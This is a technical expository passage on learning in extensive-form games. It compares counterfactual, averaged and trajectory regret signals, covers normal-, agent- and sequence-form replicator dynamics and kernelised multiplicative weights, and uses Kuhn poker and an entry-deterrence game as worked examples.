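In *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007), Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which became the standard method for solving poker games. CFR weights the regret at an information set $I$ by $\rho^{\pi_{-i}}(I)$, the probability of reaching $I$ if player *i* plays to get there and everyone else plays as usual. The regret is called "counterfactual" because it assumes that player *i* tried to reach $I$.

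Zinkevich and colleagues define counterfactual utility as already divided by the reach probability, so it is the averaged value in the terms used here. They weight by the reach probability only when they define regret. Later papers usually include the weight in the value itself. For instance, *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (2019) describes counterfactual values as similar to the action values of reinforcement learning, except that they include only the opponents' reach probabilities and are not normalised.

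The exact link between the two kinds of value comes from Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues (2018), in *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments*. In reinforcement learning, the value of an action is the average return (the payoff from there on) over the occasions when the learner was in that situation and took that action. An earlier paper had suggested that this is approximately equal to the counterfactual value if a player rarely meets the same information set twice in one game. Srinivasan and colleagues noted that under perfect recall a player never does, and that the two values can still be very different. They applied Bayes' rule to the probability of each node given the set, cancelled the player's own reach probability, and were left with

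$$Q_i^\pi(I,a) = \frac{\text{counterfactual value of } a \text{ at } I}{\rho^{\pi_{-i}}(I)}.$$

The two values are equal in a deterministic single-player game, where the divisor is 1. In poker the divisor is often tiny because chance alone makes any given hand unlikely. Under this result, a large family of reinforcement learning methods can be interpreted as rescaled versions of CFR.

### What a change of strategy gains

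The counterfactual weight has a justification that the other two lack. Suppose player *i* switches from $\pi_i$ to another strategy $\pi_i'$ and everyone else stays put. The player's gain is

$$V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi) = \sum_{I}\rho^{\pi_i'}(I)\sum_a \pi_i'(a\mid I)\,A^{c}_i(I,a),$$

where the outer sum runs over player *i*'s information sets and the advantages are those under the old strategies π. At each set, the inner sum is the average counterfactual advantage of the actions that the new strategy picks, and its weight is the new strategy's own probability of getting there.

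To prove this, we label every node with its value to player *i* under the old strategies, then play the game with player *i* using the new strategy. The changes in the label along the path of play add up to the final payoff minus the value at the root, since the labels in between cancel. The final payoff has mean $V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})$, so the expected sum of the changes is the gain.

When an opponent or chance moves, the average change is zero. The value of a node is the average of the values of the nodes that follow it, and the opponents and chance still choose among those with the old probabilities. When player *i* moves at a node *h* in *I*, the average change is $\sum_a \pi_i'(a\mid I)\,[Q_i^\pi(h,a) - V_i^\pi(h)]$. Play arrives at *h* with probability $\rho^{\pi_i'}(h)\,\rho^{\pi_{-i}}(h)$, so the gain is

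$$\sum_I \sum_{h\in I}\rho^{\pi_i'}(h)\,\rho^{\pi_{-i}}(h)\sum_a \pi_i'(a\mid I)\,\big[Q_i^\pi(h,a) - V_i^\pi(h)\big].$$

The next step uses perfect recall, which makes $\rho^{\pi_i'}(h)$ the same at every node in *I*, so it comes out of the sum over nodes. For each action, this leaves $\sum_{h\in I}\rho^{\pi_{-i}}(h)\,[Q_i^\pi(h,a) - V_i^\pi(h)]$, which is the counterfactual advantage. (Perolat and colleagues use the same cancelling argument inside a longer proof. Where they state the identity separately, the difference between the two strategies has the wrong sign.)

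Without perfect recall, the identity can fail. Suppose the forgetful player, who chooses left or right twice, wins 1 if the two choices match and 0 otherwise. If the player picks at random both times, every advantage is zero. At the second choice, for example, left wins at one node and right wins at the other, so each is worth ½ on average. The identity would then imply that no change of strategy helps, but a player who always goes left wins 1 instead of ½. The identity fails because the new strategy changes how likely the two nodes are, while the averages use the old probabilities.

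Kuhn poker gives a numerical check. When both players pick every action with probability one half, Player 1 gains 3/8 of a chip per hand by switching to a best response. Opening with a bet has a counterfactual advantage of 1/8 with each of the three cards, so always opening with a bet also gains 3/8.

Player 1 can also check the King and then call a bet. Checking has a counterfactual advantage of −1/8, but the advantages at the opening move are calculated as if Player 1 will still fold to a bet half the time. Calling has a counterfactual advantage of 1/4 at the later set, which a player who always checks the King reaches with an own reach probability of 1. The two advantages add up to 1/8, the same as for betting.

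The identity explains what a learner should accumulate. Over many rounds, with strategies $\pi^t$ in round *t*, the total that the player would have gained by using a fixed strategy $\pi_i'$ all along is

$$\sum_t\big[V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}^t) - V_i(\pi^t)\big] = \sum_{I}\rho^{\pi_i'}(I)\sum_a \pi_i'(a\mid I)\sum_t A^{c,t}_i(I,a).$$

The fixed strategy's own reach probability is the same in every round, so it can be taken outside the sum over rounds, but the opponents' reach probability changes and has to stay inside. The innermost sum is a score, and these scores are all we need from past rounds to compute the regret against any strategy. Totals of averaged or trajectory advantages are not enough for this.

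The trajectory advantage gives only the effect of changing one decision while the rest of the strategy stays as it is. If the new strategy differs from the old one at a single information set, the average advantage is zero at every other set, and the player's own reach probability for the changed set is the same as before. The gain is then the average trajectory advantage of the new choices there. In Kuhn poker with random play, if Player 1 starts to call every bet with the King but still checks only half the time, the gain is ½ × ¼ = 1/8. The trajectory advantage can undervalue a decision that would matter more if the player also changed an earlier one.

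Several related results use the same reasoning. Zinkevich and colleagues showed recursively that the regret from an information set onwards is at most the regret from the choice made there plus the regrets from the player's next sets onwards. Perfect recall ensures that different actions lead to different later sets, so no set counts twice. They used this bound to prove that low regret at every set gives low regret in the whole game. *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (2022) instead replaces the old strategy with the new one level by level from the top of the tree and adds up the differences.

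The corresponding result in reinforcement learning is the performance-difference lemma. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) proves it for one player who deviates in a Markov game, in which all players see the current state. The lemma weights each state by how often the new combination of strategies visits it. Many paths can lead to the same state, so this frequency does not generally split into one factor for the player and one for everyone else. It does split on a tree with perfect recall, which is why the opponents' factor can go into the score.

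### What each signal costs to estimate

In a large game, learners can't go through the whole tree, so they have to estimate the signals from sampled play. Suppose they play the game once with their current strategies and observe only the final payoff.

The trajectory signal is the easiest to estimate. Its estimator is the payoff divided by the probability of choosing *a* if the hand passed through *I* and the player chose *a* there, and zero otherwise. The average of these estimates is the action's trajectory value, $\rho^{\pi}(I)\,Q_i^\pi(I,a)$. The frequency of visits to *I* accounts for both reach factors, so the only divisor is the probability of one action, which Liu and colleagues keep from getting too small by requiring the players to explore.

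Estimating the counterfactual signal from the same hands also requires dividing by the player's own reach probability, a correction called an importance weight. In the example with 0.02 and 0.08, the payoff is multiplied by 4 instead of 2. But if the player's own reach probability is only 0.001, a payoff of 5 is recorded as 10,000, even though the quantity being estimated is still 0.02. Srinivasan and colleagues list the variance from these divisions as one of the two main problems with sampled CFR.

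Dividing an estimate by a known number scales its standard deviation and its average by the same factor. In the example, the standard deviation per hand is about 76 times the average for both signals, but the signals differ in absolute size. At sets the player rarely visits, the counterfactual estimates can be very large, while the trajectory estimates stay moderate and barely move the scores.

Other sampling schemes avoid the importance weight by doing more work per round. In external sampling, the algorithm tries all the player's own actions and samples only those of the opponents and chance. It reaches each information set with probability $\rho^{\pi_{-i}}(I)$, so the frequency of visits supplies the counterfactual weight. Liu and colleagues estimate that this requires exploring roughly the square root of the game's size in every round. For Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and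 a game tree of about 10⁵³⁵ nodes, that would be more than 10²⁰⁰ information sets per round, compared with at most 4,000 for a single played-out game.

Another option is to sample only the chance moves, as Zinkevich and colleagues did in 2007. Their simplified version of Texas hold'em had 1.65 trillion nodes, but the algorithm drew one deal per round and so visited only 18,496 of them each time. It ran about 750 rounds per second on one processor core. *Correlated Chance Sampling for Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) changes how external sampling draws its chance moves and leaves the rest of the estimate unchanged.

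The averaged advantage needs no reach weights. One can estimate an action's value by averaging the payoffs from the hands in which the player reached the set and chose that action. But most sets in a large game get few visits or none before the strategies change again. Researchers therefore train a critic, a function (usually a neural network) that predicts $Q_i^\pi(I,a)$ from what the player can see. Srinivasan and colleagues fit their critic to sampled returns with a squared-error loss. A critic can give values for untried actions and unvisited sets, but those predictions can be wrong, and they can lag behind the opponents' current play.

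Learned values can also help estimate the counterfactual signal. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* compares two algorithms that learn node values, DREAM and ESCHER. ESCHER computes counterfactual regrets directly from the learned values, so they have to be accurate, which takes a lot of training time. DREAM uses them only as a baseline to reduce the noise in sampled payoffs, and its estimates remain correct on average even if the baseline is poor.

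The signal a learner follows on average also depends on how often it updates each information set. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) proposed an algorithm that adds a critic's averaged advantages to the scores, but only at information sets reached in the sampled games. If each set has its own table of scores, the average change per game is the averaged advantage times the probability of visiting the set, which is the trajectory advantage. To use the averaged signal in full, a learner would have to update every set equally often.

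### The averaged signal as a varying step size

With softmax scores and a step size η, a learner using the counterfactual signal adds $\eta\,\rho^{\pi_{-i}}(I)\,A_i(I,a)$ to the score of *a* in each round. Hennes and colleagues show that this update is the same as running CFR with Hedge at every information set. Their regret bound uses a step size that stays constant over time.

If a counterfactual learner uses the step size $\eta/\rho^{\pi_{-i}}(I)$ at *I*, the reach probability cancels and the learner adds η times the averaged advantage. Using the averaged signal is therefore equivalent to using the counterfactual signal with larger steps at information sets that the opponents and chance rarely reach. Chance's part of this scaling is harmless because it never changes. In Kuhn poker, for example, chance deals each card to Player 1 with probability 1/3, which multiplies every step at the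 opening move by 3. The opponents' part changes with their strategies, so the step size depends on how they play in each round.

The averaged signal can lead the learner to the worse action. Suppose that in odd rounds the others reach *I* with probability 0.5, and *a* earns 1 less than *b* there. In even rounds they reach it with probability 0.01, and *a* earns 3 more than *b*. Over each pair of rounds, the averaged signal raises the score of *a* relative to *b* by 3 − 1 = 2, so the learner ends up almost always playing *a*. The counterfactual signal changes the same gap by 0.03 − 0.5 = −0.47 and leads to *b*. By the identity, a player who always plays towards *I* and picks *a* there earns 0.47 less per pair of rounds than one who picks *b*, so the regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

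The trajectory signal corresponds to a step size of $\eta\,\rho^{\pi_i}(I)$, which depends on the player's own play. Here the danger is that the learner avoids a part of the game and then hardly learns anything about it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives this as the reason for weighting by the opponents' reach probability alone, since updates then continue at sets that the player rarely visits. (They still stop if the opponents never let play get there.)

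Hennes and colleagues showed a similar effect in a one-move game by comparing Hedge with softmax policy gradient, which multiplies each action's update by the probability of that action. In repeated matching pennies, the opponent showed heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the switch, the policy gradient learner had nearly stopped playing tails, so its score for tails recovered slowly. Its regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, and linearly once they added a third action that always loses. Hedge's regret stayed constant. In a game tree, the trajectory signal contains the probabilities of all the player's earlier choices, so the slowdown can be much greater deep in the game.

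Liu and colleagues treat all three signals by defining a multiplier that converts each one into the counterfactual value. The multiplier is 1 for the counterfactual signal, $\rho^{\pi_{-i}}(I)$ for the averaged signal and $1/\rho^{\pi_i}(I)$ for the trajectory signal. Their convergence proof requires the multiplier to stay within fixed positive bounds and to change little from one round to the next. Forced exploration keeps it within the bounds. They keep the changes small by using lower learning rates near the top of the tree than further down, so that the probability of reaching a decision changes slowly compared with the strategy there.

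## Replicator dynamics over whole strategies: normal, agent and sequence form

An older approach ignores information sets and applies the replicator equation to complete plans. It treats each pure strategy as a single action, as if the players committed to their plans before the game started, so the theory of one-move games applies directly. In the biological version, each member of a population carries one plan, and plans with higher payoffs become more common. This approach doesn't require choosing an update signal, but it needs a weight for every plan, and even small game trees have a great many plans.

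### The normal form and its size

The normal form of a game is the table of payoffs for every combination of pure strategies. *Efficient Evolutionary Dynamics with Extensive–Form Games* (Gatti, Panozzo and Restelli, 2013) illustrates it with a small tree. Player 1 either ends the game with L₁ or continues with R₁. Player 2 then picks l or r. Player 1 sees this choice and picks L₂ or R₂ after l, or L₃ or R₃ after r. Player 1 has three decisions with two actions each, and therefore 2³ = 8 pure strategies. The four that start with L₁ all end the game immediately, so merging them leaves five. The table without such duplicates is called the reduced normal form.

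Merging duplicate plans slows the growth but doesn't stop it. In Kuhn poker, Player 1 has three options for each card (bet, check then fold, or check then call), which gives 3³ = 27 reduced plans instead of 64. With a deck of 13 cards there would be 3¹³ (about 1.6 million), although Player 1 would have only 26 information sets.

### The agent form

The agent form avoids plans by treating each information set as a separate player, or agent. All the agents of one player receive that player's payoff. If each agent follows the replicator equation, the probability of action *a* at *I* changes at the rate

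$$\dot\pi_i(a\mid I) = \pi_i(a\mid I)\,\big[V_i(\text{play } a \text{ at } I,\ \text{otherwise }\pi) - V_i(\pi)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the gain from changing only one decision, which is the trajectory advantage. Agent-form replicator dynamics are therefore the same as score-based learning with the trajectory signal.

This can lead to bad play even without an opponent. Suppose a player can stop and get 4, or continue and then choose between an action worth 10 and one worth 0. Initially, the player continues with probability 10% and, after continuing, takes the 10 with probability 10%. Continuing is then worth only 1 on average, so the agent at the first decision continues less and less, which slows down learning by the agent at the second. The probability of taking the 10 levels off at about 14%, and the player ends up stopping with 4. In the normal form, the plan to continue and take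 the 10 has the highest payoff from the start, and its probability converges to 1.

*Sequence–Form and Evolutionary Dynamics* (Gatti and Restelli, 2016) reports that Ross Cressman, Andrea Gaunersdorfer and Jean-François Wen found in 2000 that the two forms can also lead to different play in games with chance moves. One possible cause is correlation between decisions. Suppose chance determines whether a player chooses between *a* and *b* or between *c* and *d*, and the two choices are unrelated. If half the population uses the plan (*a*, *c*) and the other half uses (*b*, *d*), the share of *a* grows when *c* does better than *d*, even if *a* and *b* have equal payoffs. Agents at separate information sets cannot be linked in this way. If the share of each plan starts out as the product of the shares of its actions, the continuous-time normal-form dynamics preserve this, and the two forms agree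 in this game.

### The sequence form

The sequence form, which I. Romanovskii introduced in 1962 and Bernhard von Stengel developed in 1996, represents whole strategies without listing them. A sequence is the list of a player's own actions leading to some point in the game, and its weight *x*(*q*) is the product of those actions' probabilities. The empty sequence has weight 1. At each of the player's information sets, the weights of the sequences that add one action to the sequence leading there must sum to that sequence's weight.

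Player 1 has seven sequences in Gatti and colleagues' tree, including the empty one, and 13 in Kuhn poker. With a 13-card deck, player 1 would have 53 sequences and 1.6 million plans. Each payoff belongs to one combination of sequences, so a player's expected payoff is linear in the weights on the player's own sequences, just as it is in a one-move game.

The weights look like action probabilities, but the ordinary replicator update does not work on them. In discrete time, that update multiplies each weight by its action's payoff and divides by the average payoff. Gatti and colleagues apply it to their tree with Player 1 playing L₁ a third of the time, mixing equally between L₂ and R₂, and always playing R₃, while Player 2 always plays l. Player 1 gets 2 from L₁ and 3 from either L₂ or R₂, so the average payoff is 8/3.

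| Sequence | Weight now | Ordinary update | Payoff of playing towards it | Corrected update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 0 | 8/3 | 1 |
| L₁ | 1/3 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 |
| R₁ | 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 3/4 |
| R₁L₂ | 1/3 | 3/8 | 3 | 3/8 |
| R₁R₂ | 1/3 | 3/8 | 3 | 3/8 |
| R₁L₃ | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| R₁R₃ | 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 3/4 |

The ordinary update gives weight zero to the empty sequence, which must have weight 1, and to R₁, although R₁L₂ and R₁R₂ still have positive weight. The payoff table has no entry for sequences that don't end the game, so the update treats them as worthless. (Gatti and colleagues print 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 for the three positive results. Those numbers don't fit the payoffs of their tree, but the constraints fail either way.)

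Their correction gives each sequence the payoff of a complete strategy. Let $g_q$ be the strategy that takes the actions in *q* wherever they come up and otherwise follows current play. The new rule, for player *i*, is

$$x(q,t+1) = x(q,t)\,\frac{V_i(g_q,\pi_{-i})}{V_i(\pi)}.$$

The last column of the table satisfies all the constraints, and Gatti and colleagues prove that this always happens. This holds because playing towards *q* and then as usual is a mixture of playing towards each one-action extension of *q* at the next information set, weighted by the current probabilities. Payoffs are linear, so the updated weights of the extensions add up to the updated weight of *q*.

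They also prove that the rule gives the same distribution over outcomes as the normal-form replicator. The weight of a sequence is the total probability of the plans that contain it. One normal-form update scales that total in proportion to the average payoff of those plans. If that average equals the payoff of $g_q$, the two updates agree on every sequence and therefore on every outcome.

The two payoffs are equal only if the rest of the plan is independent of whether the player chooses the actions in *q*, and the discrete update can break this independence. Suppose chance picks one of two choices with equal probability, the first between *a*, worth 4, and *b*, worth 2, and the second between *c*, worth 4, and *d*, worth 2. A lone player starts by choosing each action with probability one half, independently across the two choices. After one round, both rules give *a* probability 7/12. After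 two, the normal-form rule gives 300/456 and the sequence-form rule gives 301/456. They differ because the normal-form rule multiplies each plan's weight by the sum of two expected payoffs, and this sum doesn't split into a factor for each choice, so the choices become correlated.

So the discrete theorem holds for one step from independent choices, but not in general for whole paths. In continuous time the weights grow exponentially, and the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the equivalence is exact if the choices start out independent.

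### The local rule inside the whole-strategy rule

In continuous time, the corrected dynamics are $\dot x(q)/x(q) = V_i(g_q,\pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi)$. Let *q* lead to information set *I*, and write *qa* for *q* followed by *a*. The probability of *a* at *I* is *x*(*qa*)/*x*(*q*), so its logarithm changes at the rate

$$\frac{\dot\pi_i(a\mid I)}{\pi_i(a\mid I)} = V_i(g_{qa},\pi_{-i}) - V_i(g_q,\pi_{-i}) = A^c_i(I,a).$$

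The strategies $g_{qa}$ and $g_q$ both play towards *I* with certainty and differ only in what they do at *I*, so the difference between their payoffs is the counterfactual advantage of *a*.

In continuous time, replicator dynamics over whole plans are equivalent to running a separate replicator equation with the counterfactual signal at each information set, provided that both start from the same strategy and its choices at different information sets are independent. The agent form differs by a factor of the player's own reach probability.

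Gatti and Restelli show that this factor can reverse the direction of change. In their version of the tree, Player 1 gets 4 from L₁, 6 from L₂ and 9 from R₂, with the same strategies as before. R₁ is worth 7.5 and current play is worth 19/3, so R₁ has an advantage of 7/6. At the later decision, L₂ has an advantage of 6 − 7.5 = −3/2. In the normal-form dynamics, the weight of R₁L₂ changes at a relative rate of 7/6 − 3/2 = −1/3. The agent form multiplies the second advantage by Player 1's reach probability of 2/3, so the rate becomes 7/6 − 1 = +1/6. Gatti and Restelli also prove that, outside degenerate games, the two dynamics agree only if no player moves twice in the same play.

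### Regret and Lanctot's experiments

In continuous time, the equivalence also means that the logarithmic regret bound for one-move games still holds. In Kuhn poker, each player has 64 plans, so if all plans start with equal weight, each player's total regret never exceeds log 64, or about 4.2. The pair of average strategies after time *T* therefore has a NashConv of at most about 8.3/*T*.

For discrete steps, Lanctot (2014), in *Further Developments of Extensive-Form Replicator Dynamics using the Sequence-Form Representation*, extended the equivalence argument to any number of players and looked for a regret guarantee. Lanctot rewrote the corrected update at a single information set as polynomial weights, a known low-regret rule that multiplies each action's probability by one minus η times the action's loss and then rescales. An action's loss is the gap between the best counterfactual value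 at the set and its own, divided by the gap between the best and the worst. The step size η is the gap between the best and worst counterfactual values divided by the highest payoff from playing towards any action at the set.

Lanctot's theorem requires η to be at most one half at every set in every round. This can fail, for example, when the opponent steers play to a decision where one action wins for certain and another loses for certain. Where it holds, the player's average regret after *T* rounds is at most

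$$\Delta\,N\left(\frac{\log A}{\eta\,T} + \frac{\eta\,Q}{T}\right),$$

where Δ is the payoff range, *N* the player's number of information sets, *A* the largest number of actions at any of them and *Q* a sum of squared losses of the best action in hindsight. Lanctot concludes that the average strategies converge to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

The bound is weaker than that, because its first term goes to zero but its second need not. With two actions, every loss is 0 or 1 unless the actions tie, so *Q* counts the rounds in which the action that was better overall did worse. Where a player has to mix, this number normally grows in proportion to *T*, so the second term levels off at a constant proportional to η. The player cannot freely shrink η over time, because the payoffs determine it.

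The range of counterfactual values at a set changes from round to round, but the proof also replaces it with a fixed maximum inside a sum of positive and negative terms. This step is not valid in general, for the same reason that the averaged signal can lead to the wrong action.

In Lanctot's experiments, the averages nonetheless approach equilibrium. The experiments use Kuhn poker with *n* players and *n* + 1 cards, and add 3 to every payoff to keep the multipliers positive. With two players, the first reported NashConv was 0.916, which matches the value for random play, 11/12. It fell to 0.096 by iteration 300 and was below 0.001 at iteration 100,000.

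For larger games, Lanctot measured the most any one player could gain by deviating. With three players, this was about 0.0017 for the average strategies after 100,000 iterations, while an earlier run of CFR had reached 0.0045 after 10⁸ iterations. With four players, it was about 0.0093 after 10,000 iterations. No theorem guaranteed these results, since low regret with more than two players guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium.

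With three players, the gain available against the current strategies fluctuated more than it did for the average strategies, although some of the current strategies' probabilities settled quickly. Duane Szafron, Richard Gibson and Nathan Sturtevant had derived a family of equilibria for this game in 2013, so Lanctot could measure the distance to the probabilities that these equilibria require. After 10,000 iterations, the distance was 0.026 for the average strategies and 0.0002 for the current strategies. Lanctot suggests that each player may have been switching between different near-equilibrium strategies that do badly together.

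### Kernelised multiplicative weights

Hedge multiplies weights by exponentials of payoffs, so it preserves independence between choices at any step size. *Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games* (Farina, Lee and colleagues, 2022) shows that it can therefore run exactly on the normal form without storing the plans.

A plan's total payoff is the sum of the payoffs credited to its sequences. Let *b*(*q*) be the exponential of η times the total credited to *q* so far. The weight of a plan under Hedge is then the product of *b*(*q*) over the sequences it contains. The algorithm needs the sum of these products over all plans, and the tree allows us to compute it from the bottom up:

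$$K_I = \sum_a b(Ia)\prod_{I'} K_{I'}, \qquad \pi_i(a\mid I) = \frac{b(Ia)\prod_{I'}K_{I'}}{K_I}.$$

Here *Ia* is the sequence that ends with *a* at *I*, and *I*′ runs over the player's next information sets after it. For Player 1 in Kuhn poker with a given card, the sum is *b*(bet) + *b*(check) × [*b*(fold) + *b*(call)], which expands to one term for each of the three plans. The sum over all 27 plans is the product of the sums for the three cards. At the start every *b* is 1, so Player 1 bets with probability 1/3, because betting is one of the three plans.

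The name comes from kernel methods in machine learning, which compute the inner product of two very long vectors without writing the vectors out. Here the vectors have one entry per plan. Farina and colleagues need one such computation for each sequence plus one more, which would take quadratic time if done separately. They reuse partial sums so that a whole round takes time linear in the number of sequences.

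The regret bound for Hedge in one-move games then applies directly and grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of plans. Farina and colleagues express it as proportional to √(*S* *T* log *A*), where *S* is the largest total weight that a strategy can put on its sequences (7 for Player 1 in Kuhn poker). Their bound for CFR with Hedge at each information set is proportional to *S*√(*T* log *A*).

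They also run an optimistic version that counts the most recent payoffs twice, as a prediction of the next round. If all players use it with suitable step sizes, each player's regret grows only as a power of log *T*. In two-player zero-sum games, a suitable schedule of step sizes makes the current strategies converge to equilibrium. With a constant step size, they converge exponentially fast if the normal form has a unique equilibrium. Kuhn poker doesn't meet this condition, since Player 1 has infinitely many equilibrium strategies. In tests on three- and four-player Kuhn and Leduc poker, regret levelled off under the optimistic version but kept growing under CFR, although the optimistic version diverged in three-player Leduc at the largest step size.

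### Finite steps separate the two approaches

Kernelised Hedge and CFR with Hedge follow the same continuous dynamics as their steps shrink, if they start from the same strategies. With finite steps, they differ in how they credit an early action for what happens later. CFR credits it with what the player's current strategy earns afterwards. The kernelised rule adds up the weights of the plans that contain the action, giving more weight to plans that did well.

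The King in Kuhn poker shows how CFR with Hedge differs from the normal-form rule. Suppose both players start with probability one half on every action, and the step size is 6, which is far too large for practical use but keeps the numbers simple. Multiplied by the step size, the first round's payoffs with the King are 3 for betting, 0 for checking and folding, and 3 for checking and calling. CFR with Hedge values checking at 1.5, because the player's current strategy folds to a bet half the time. It then bets with probability e³/(e³ + e^1.5), or about 82%. The normal-form rule gives equal growth to the two plans that earned 3, and bets about 66% of the time. Both rules now call a bet with probability 95%, so CFR's low value for checking was already out of date when the player used it.

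The discrepancy per round shrinks with the square of the step size. In a single round from the same strategies, the kernelised rule gives the earlier action at least as much credit as CFR does, because the logarithm of an average of exponentials is never less than the average of the exponents.

Bai, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Efficient Phi-Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games via Online Mirror Descent* that the kernelised rule produces exactly the same strategies as online mirror descent with dilated entropy, which researchers had already been using on game trees for years. At each step, online mirror descent chooses the strategy that maximises expected payoff, given the latest payoffs, minus a penalty for distance from the previous strategy. In the dilated version, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and previous strategies at each information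 set, weighted by the player's own probability of reaching that set under the new strategy and summed over the sets.

Farina and colleagues had listed the two as different methods and gave dilated entropy a much worse regret bound, one that grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. The algorithm is the same, and only the analysis differed. Fan, Kroer and Farina (2024), in *On the Optimality of Dilated Entropy and Lower Bounds for Online Learning*, later derived the better guarantee directly, without going through the normal form. They also proved that dilated entropy is an optimal penalty up to logarithmic factors.

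### Evolutionary stability in the sequence form

*Computing Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) instead uses the sequence form to find evolutionarily stable strategies, which a small group of mutants with any other strategy cannot invade. The mutants must do worse than the existing strategy against the existing population, or do equally well against it but worse against other mutants. The algorithm searches for symmetric equilibria, in which both players use the same strategy, and checks whether a mutant could invade each one.

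The main example is a game between two groups of cancer cells. Chance sets the intensity of therapy to low or high with equal probability. After receiving a private signal that is right 80% of the time, each group proliferates, becomes resistant or goes dormant. The algorithm found seven symmetric equilibria in 0.287 seconds. All of them proliferate after a favourable signal, and only the three that don't randomise after an unfavourable signal are evolutionarily stable. Across 25 random games with five signals and six actions, the algorithm found an average of 11.56 symmetric equilibria and 0.96 evolutionarily stable strategies per game. Eleven of the games had at least one stable strategy.

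The paper adds no new dynamics and doesn't test whether replicator paths reach the stable strategies. It also says Gatti and colleagues showed that evolution on the tree can differ sharply from evolution in the normal form, but their central theorem is that the two are equivalent. The sharp differences arise with the agent form.

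## Decisions that are never reached: which equilibrium the dynamics select

Some Nash equilibria, like the one in Sakos's tree where Player 1 avoids X, depend on bad plans for decisions that never come up. The signal that score-based learners accumulate can affect whether they settle at such an equilibrium.

### An empty threat under the counterfactual signal

Suppose a firm, the entrant, decides whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. If the entrant stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can accommodate, which gives the entrant 2 and the incumbent 1, or fight, which gives both 0.

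In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates. In other equilibria, the entrant stays out because the incumbent would fight at least half the time. This threat is not credible, because an incumbent who faced entry would lose 1 by fighting.

Let *e* be the probability of entry and *f* the probability of fighting. Entry earns 2(1 − *f*) on average and staying out earns 1. Once entry has happened, accommodating earns 1 more than fighting, but the counterfactual signal multiplies this difference by *e*, the probability that the entrant lets the incumbent move at all. The replicator equations are therefore

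$$\dot e = e(1-e)(1-2f), \qquad \dot f = -e\,f(1-f).$$

Each player moves only once, so these are also the replicator equations over whole strategies, and the trajectory signal gives them too.

The logarithm of 1 − *e* changes at the rate −*e*(1 − 2*f*), and so does the logarithm of *f*(1 − *f*). The ratio

$$\frac{1-e}{f(1-f)}$$

is therefore constant along every path. If play starts at *e* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.9, the ratio is 0.9/0.09 = 10. Entry doesn't pay while *f* is above one half, so *e* falls towards zero. There, *f*(1 − *f*) must equal 0.1, which gives *f* ≈ 0.887. At that point entry would earn about 0.23 instead of 1, so the players have reached a Nash equilibrium that rests on the empty threat.

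The incumbent learns that fighting is a mistake, but too slowly. Its score gap between fighting and accommodating starts at ln 9 ≈ 2.2 and would have to fall to zero before entry became worthwhile. The gap falls at the rate *e*, which is also shrinking, so even over unlimited time the total fall is only 0.13.

The conserved ratio also determines which starting points lead to this outcome. Entry dies out if *f* starts above one half and *e* starts no higher than (2*f* − 1)². With *f* = 0.9 this threshold is 0.64, so even an entrant who initially enters 60% of the time eventually stays out. If the two starting probabilities are drawn independently and uniformly at random, entry dies out with probability 1/6.

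### The same game under the averaged signal

Using the averaged signal removes the factor *e* from the incumbent's equation, which becomes $\dot f = -f(1-f)$. The entrant's equation stays the same because nobody moves before the entrant. The incumbent's score gap falls at a constant rate of 1, so from the same starting point *f* drops below one half at time ln 9, or about 2.2.

The conserved quantity is now *e f*(1 − *f*)/(1 − *e*), which equals 0.01. When *f* reaches one half, the odds of entry are 0.04, so *e* reaches its minimum of 1/26, or about 0.038. After that, entering yields more than staying out, and *e* rises. It returns to 0.1 by time 4.4, passes one half at about 6.8 and approaches 1. Every starting point with all probabilities positive leads to the same subgame-perfect outcome.

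The counterfactual weight removes the pressure to learn at decisions that opponents stop reaching. In the entry game, the entrant stops entering because the incumbent threatens to fight, which is the behaviour that needs correcting. The incumbent does better when this threat survives, since it ends up with a payoff of 2 under the counterfactual signal and 1 under the averaged signal. The threat is worth keeping as long as it keeps the entrant out.

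The argument for the averaged signal extends to any finite game of perfect information, in which players see all earlier moves, if backward induction gives a unique answer. Backward induction finds the best action at the last decisions first, then works back to the root. At a last decision, the averaged advantage doesn't depend on how play got there, so the best action's lead in score grows steadily and its probability goes to 1. The values one step earlier then approach their backward-induction values, so the best action's probability goes to 1 there too, and so on back to the root.

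This argument fails with hidden information, because an action's value at an information set depends on how likely each node in the set is, and therefore on earlier play. It also requires the learner to update every decision equally often, which doesn't happen when the learner updates from sampled play.

### Why these equilibria are never strict

An equilibrium that leaves a decision unreached can't be strict. The player who would move there can plan a different action without changing anyone's payoff, so the equilibrium plan isn't the only best response. Such an equilibrium can't attract all nearby paths by itself, even if it is subgame-perfect. The entry game's subgame-perfect equilibrium is strict because play reaches both decisions.

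Flokas and colleagues' theorem that only strict equilibria attract often doesn't apply to game trees, because unused plans can earn as much as the ones in use. For example, if the entrant stays out, the incumbent earns the same whether it plans to fight or accommodate.

Ganzfried removes some of these ties by treating strategies as identical when they give every sequence the same weight. This merges plans that differ only after moves the player never makes, but the incumbent's plans to fight and to accommodate still count as different when the entrant stays out and the incumbent never has to choose.

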